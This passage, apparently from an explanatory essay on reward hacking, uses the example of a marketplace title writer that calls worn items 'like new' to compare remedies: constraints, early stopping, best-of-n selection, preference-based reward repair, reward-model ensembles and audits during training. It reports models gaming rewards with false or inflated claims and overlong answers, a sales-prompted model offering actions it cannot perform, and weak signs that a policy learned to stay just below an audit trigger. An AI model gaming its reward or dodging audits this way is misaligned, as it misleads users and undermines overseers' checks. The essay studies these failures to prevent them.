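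A penalty lowers the reward for each false claim, but a false claim that earns enough clicks is still rewarded overall. A constraint would instead cap the share of claims that can be false, however many clicks they earned.

Tannenbaum (2026), in *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, proposes this for AI sales agents. The agent would maximise *qualified progress*, which means steps towards a sale to a customer whom the product suits, minus a penalty for offering to do things it can't do. It would do so subject to three limits:

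- product fit must be at least τ_f
- support for its claims must be at least τ_c
- harm to consumers must be at most τ_h

Tannenbaum calls this a "normative design proposal". It says what an agent ought to optimise, and nobody has trained an agent on it in the paper. (His company also has commercial links with Javo, a sales agent.)

The paper's small pilot illustrates the problem that the constraints address. Tannenbaum gave a GPT-5-nano model five invented shopping scenarios, first as a general assistant and then as a responsible sales representative. With the sales instructions, all five replies proposed a concrete next step, up from two, but the number with a clear and correct choice of product stayed at three. The sales version recommended a 24-month contract to a buyer who expected to outgrow an office after six months. Four of the five sales replies also offered to do things the model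 could not do, such as ship a cable. Five scenarios are far too few to estimate how often this happens.

*Sail into the Headwind* (2024) mentions earlier work that used constrained training to combine several reward models and set the weight on each. For a marketplace, the difficulty is choosing and measuring the limits. If 5 percent of items are worn, a rule that 95 percent of titles must be accurate allows a false title on every worn item, so the developer needs a separate limit for worn items.

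Even that limit is only as reliable as the grounding check. Suppose the rule allows the check to flag at most 6 percent of titles for worn items. Of the sellers' own titles, 4 percent say "like new" and the check catches 80 percent of those, so it flags 3.2 percent of the total and the sellers' titles pass. A policy that calls every worn item "hardly used" also passes, because the check flags only 5 percent of its titles.

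### Optimising less

A developer who can't fix the reward can stop training on it early. One of the simpler rewards Kim and Seo tested was the number of words in the chatbot's answer. For the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps, training on it improved the answers, as scored by the larger reward model. After that the answers got steadily worse while the reward kept rising. Singhal and colleagues had earlier found that rewarding length worked well, but Kim and Seo point out that the earlier study trained for at most 400 steps.

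Another option is to leave the model unchanged and pick the best of a few candidates, as Kuaishou did with its notifications. In the "like new" marketplace, the base model would write n titles for each listing, and the site would publish the one expected to get the most clicks.

| Candidates (n) | "Like new" on good items | "Like new" on worn items | Clicks | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 4% | 5.68 | 4.40 |
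| 2 | 96% | 8% | 6.08 | 4.53 |
| 3 | 99% | 12% | 6.21 | 4.41 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 15% | 6.30 | 4.24 |
| 8 | 100% | 28% | 6.56 | 3.61 |
| 16 | 100% | 48% | 6.96 | 2.60 |

Choosing between two candidates gives a value of 4.53, compared with 4.42 for the best KL penalty. A KL penalty multiplies the odds of the phrase by the same amount for every item. Choosing between two titles multiplies the odds by six for good items but only by two for worn ones, because the base model rarely generates a false title for them. This advantage comes entirely from sellers rarely overselling worn items. If they had oversold worn items as often as they praised good ones, the site would publish a false title for 96 percent of worn items with two candidates.

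With four candidates, clicks are up by 11 percent but buyers are already worse off than before. To find the best number of candidates, number of training steps or β, the developer has to inspect some titles for worn items at each setting. Even the best setting falls well short of the best policy's 5, because the reward is still higher for the false title.

### Correcting the reward where it is wrong

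In the "like new" example, the reward's only fault is that it scores a false title for a worn item above an honest one. Lowering the reward for those false titles by more than 4 clicks would repair it, and learning that correction should take much less data than learning a whole new reward.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, developed preference-based reward repair (PBRR), a method that looks for corrections of this kind. It keeps the developer's original reward and adds a learned correction, which starts at zero.

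1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Show people pairs of results, one from this policy and one from a trusted reference policy, and ask which they prefer.
3. Adjust the correction so that the reward agrees with people's choices.
4. Repeat with the corrected reward.

Many corrections could make the reward agree with people's choices, so PBRR adds two training terms that favour small, specific corrections. The first keeps the correction near zero for pairs that the original reward already ranked correctly. The second applies to pairs that it ranked wrongly and keeps the correction near zero for the result people preferred, so the method tends to lower the reward of the other result instead of raising the reward of the preferred one. Both terms fade as training continues, in case the original reward was wrong in some other way.

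For a marketplace, the reference policy could be the base model. People would compare "Like new wool jacket" with the base model's title for the same torn jacket, and the correction would lower the reward for the false title. For a jacket in good condition, their preferences would match the clicks, and the reward would stay the same.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR in simulations of pandemic policy, insulin dosing and traffic, and in a simple tomato-watering game. It matched or beat every alternative in all four, including methods that learned a reward from scratch. It usually needed fewer comparisons and was more stable. It also outperformed the reference policy each time, so the reference policy doesn't have to be very good.

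However, the comparisons in these tests came from the true reward, with some random error, rather than from people, so the tests leave out the goal gap. Someone who sees only the titles may well prefer "Flawless wool jacket", and PBRR would then preserve the mistake. The people making the comparisons need to see the jacket, or at least an honest description of it.

The researchers also prove that PBRR ends with a policy at least as good as the reference, but the proof assumes unlimited data and error-free comparisons. In the insulin simulation, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse again. The researchers did not test the method on language models, which have far more possible outputs, and where a correction learned for "like new" might not cover "hardly used".

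If the reward is wrong because of a known confounder, such as price, Loghmani's method of subtracting its effect is a more direct correction.

### Combining several reward models

One way to correct some errors with fewer resources is to train several reward models and combine their scores. If one model overrates a gibberish title, the others may bring the average down. Eisenstein and colleagues tested groups of five models, combining their scores by taking the average, the median, the lowest score, or the average minus the standard deviation, which penalises disagreement. The choice made little difference, and the plain average was usually the best or close to it.

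How the five models differed mattered more. When reward models picked the best of several summaries of Reddit posts, the picks of a group with separate initial training beat the starting model's summaries 90 percent of the time. The picks of a group that differed only in fine-tuning won 87.3 percent of the time, and those of a single reward model won 85.3 percent of the time. In reinforcement learning, groups with separate initial training also led to the fewest cases in which the reward rose while quality fell.

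Giving each reward model in a group its own initial training takes a lot of compute, so most later work has looked for ways to use less. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists several, such as giving one shared model several final layers, training small add-ons to the same model, or averaging the weights of several reward models. But these methods may lose some of the variety that makes a group useful.

Averaging the scores of several reward models does not remove an error that they all make. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, training on the combined score produced the same overuse of lists and overlong summaries as training on a single reward model, and the summaries also copied more from the source. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same limit for models that learn school mathematics from other models' judgments of their answers. With several judges, the reward rose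 more smoothly, but late in training accuracy still fell while the reward kept rising.

A group can even do harm. In their experiments for *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues rewarded a policy with the lower of the Qwen and Llama reward models' scores. AI judges preferred its answers to those of the starting model 61.4 percent of the time, compared with 66.6 percent when training used the Qwen reward model alone. The answers also grew to 728 tokens on average, up from about 420. (A penalty on length did no better, at 60.4 percent.)

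For a title writer, combining click models would also leave the goal gap untouched.

### Auditing during training

The remaining repair is to measure the true objective directly for only some of the titles. Wang and colleagues did this by auditing a random share of the policy's answers during training. Unaudited answers get the ordinary reward. Audited answers get their gold score, minus a penalty if the ordinary reward overrated them by more than a set tolerance. The penalty is F times the excess.

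They wanted to know whether frequent small fines work better than rare large ones. The economist Gary Becker's model of crime predicts no difference if the chance of an audit times the size of the fine stays the same. The researchers therefore kept that product at 1 and varied the chance of an audit and the size of the fine.

| Share of answers audited | Size of fine (F) | Preferred to the starting model's answers |
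|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| 5% | 0 (gold score only) | 68.0% |
| All | 0 (gold score only) | 75.7% |

Frequent mild audits did better. Each tenfold increase in the share of answers audited raised the win rate by about 4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 6.5). Most of the improvement came as the share rose from 2 to 5 percent. Auditing more answers also brings more gold scores into training, which helps in itself, but the result for 5 percent audits with no fine suggests that the fines accounted for most of the improvement.

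Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise. When fines are rare and very large, a few unlucky answers dominate an update, and the policy learns less from everything else. The "like new" marketplace would have this problem too. At the start of training, only 20 titles in 1,000 are false, so a fine occurs about once in every 2,500 titles if inspectors audit 2 percent of titles, and about once in every 250 if they audit 20 percent.

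An accurate audit can use as high a fine as necessary, because an inspector holding the jacket seldom mistakes a true claim for a false one. If inspectors examine 5 percent of the items, the fine for a false claim has to exceed 80 clicks. The grounding check needs the same penalty when it misses 95 percent of the "hardly used" titles, but a penalty that high stopped the model from calling good items "like new", because the check sometimes flagged true claims. An inspector will also recognise that "hardly used" is false even if nobody has seen a model write it before.

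One way to save money is to audit only suspicious titles. Wang and colleagues tested this approach by auditing an answer whenever the Qwen reward model scored it much higher than the Llama one. The win rate was 73.1 percent, the best of any partial audit. But the gap between the two models' scores kept growing on the policy's answers, so the share audited rose from a planned 5 percent to 8.2 percent. Per audit, choosing answers at random worked about as well. A slight surplus of answers also fell just below the gap that triggered an audit, which may mean that the policy was learning to avoid audits. This evidence is weak, because the difference from random audits could be due to chance.

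The audits in these experiments were scores from larger reward models, each computed in a fraction of a second. Each run produced about 307,000 answers, so auditing 5 percent of them meant about 15,000 audits. Sending people to examine 15,000 items would be expensive for a marketplace, and training would have to wait for the results. The marketplace could begin with items its staff have already inspected, such as returned goods, though a larger share of these would be worn or badly described than on the site as a whole.
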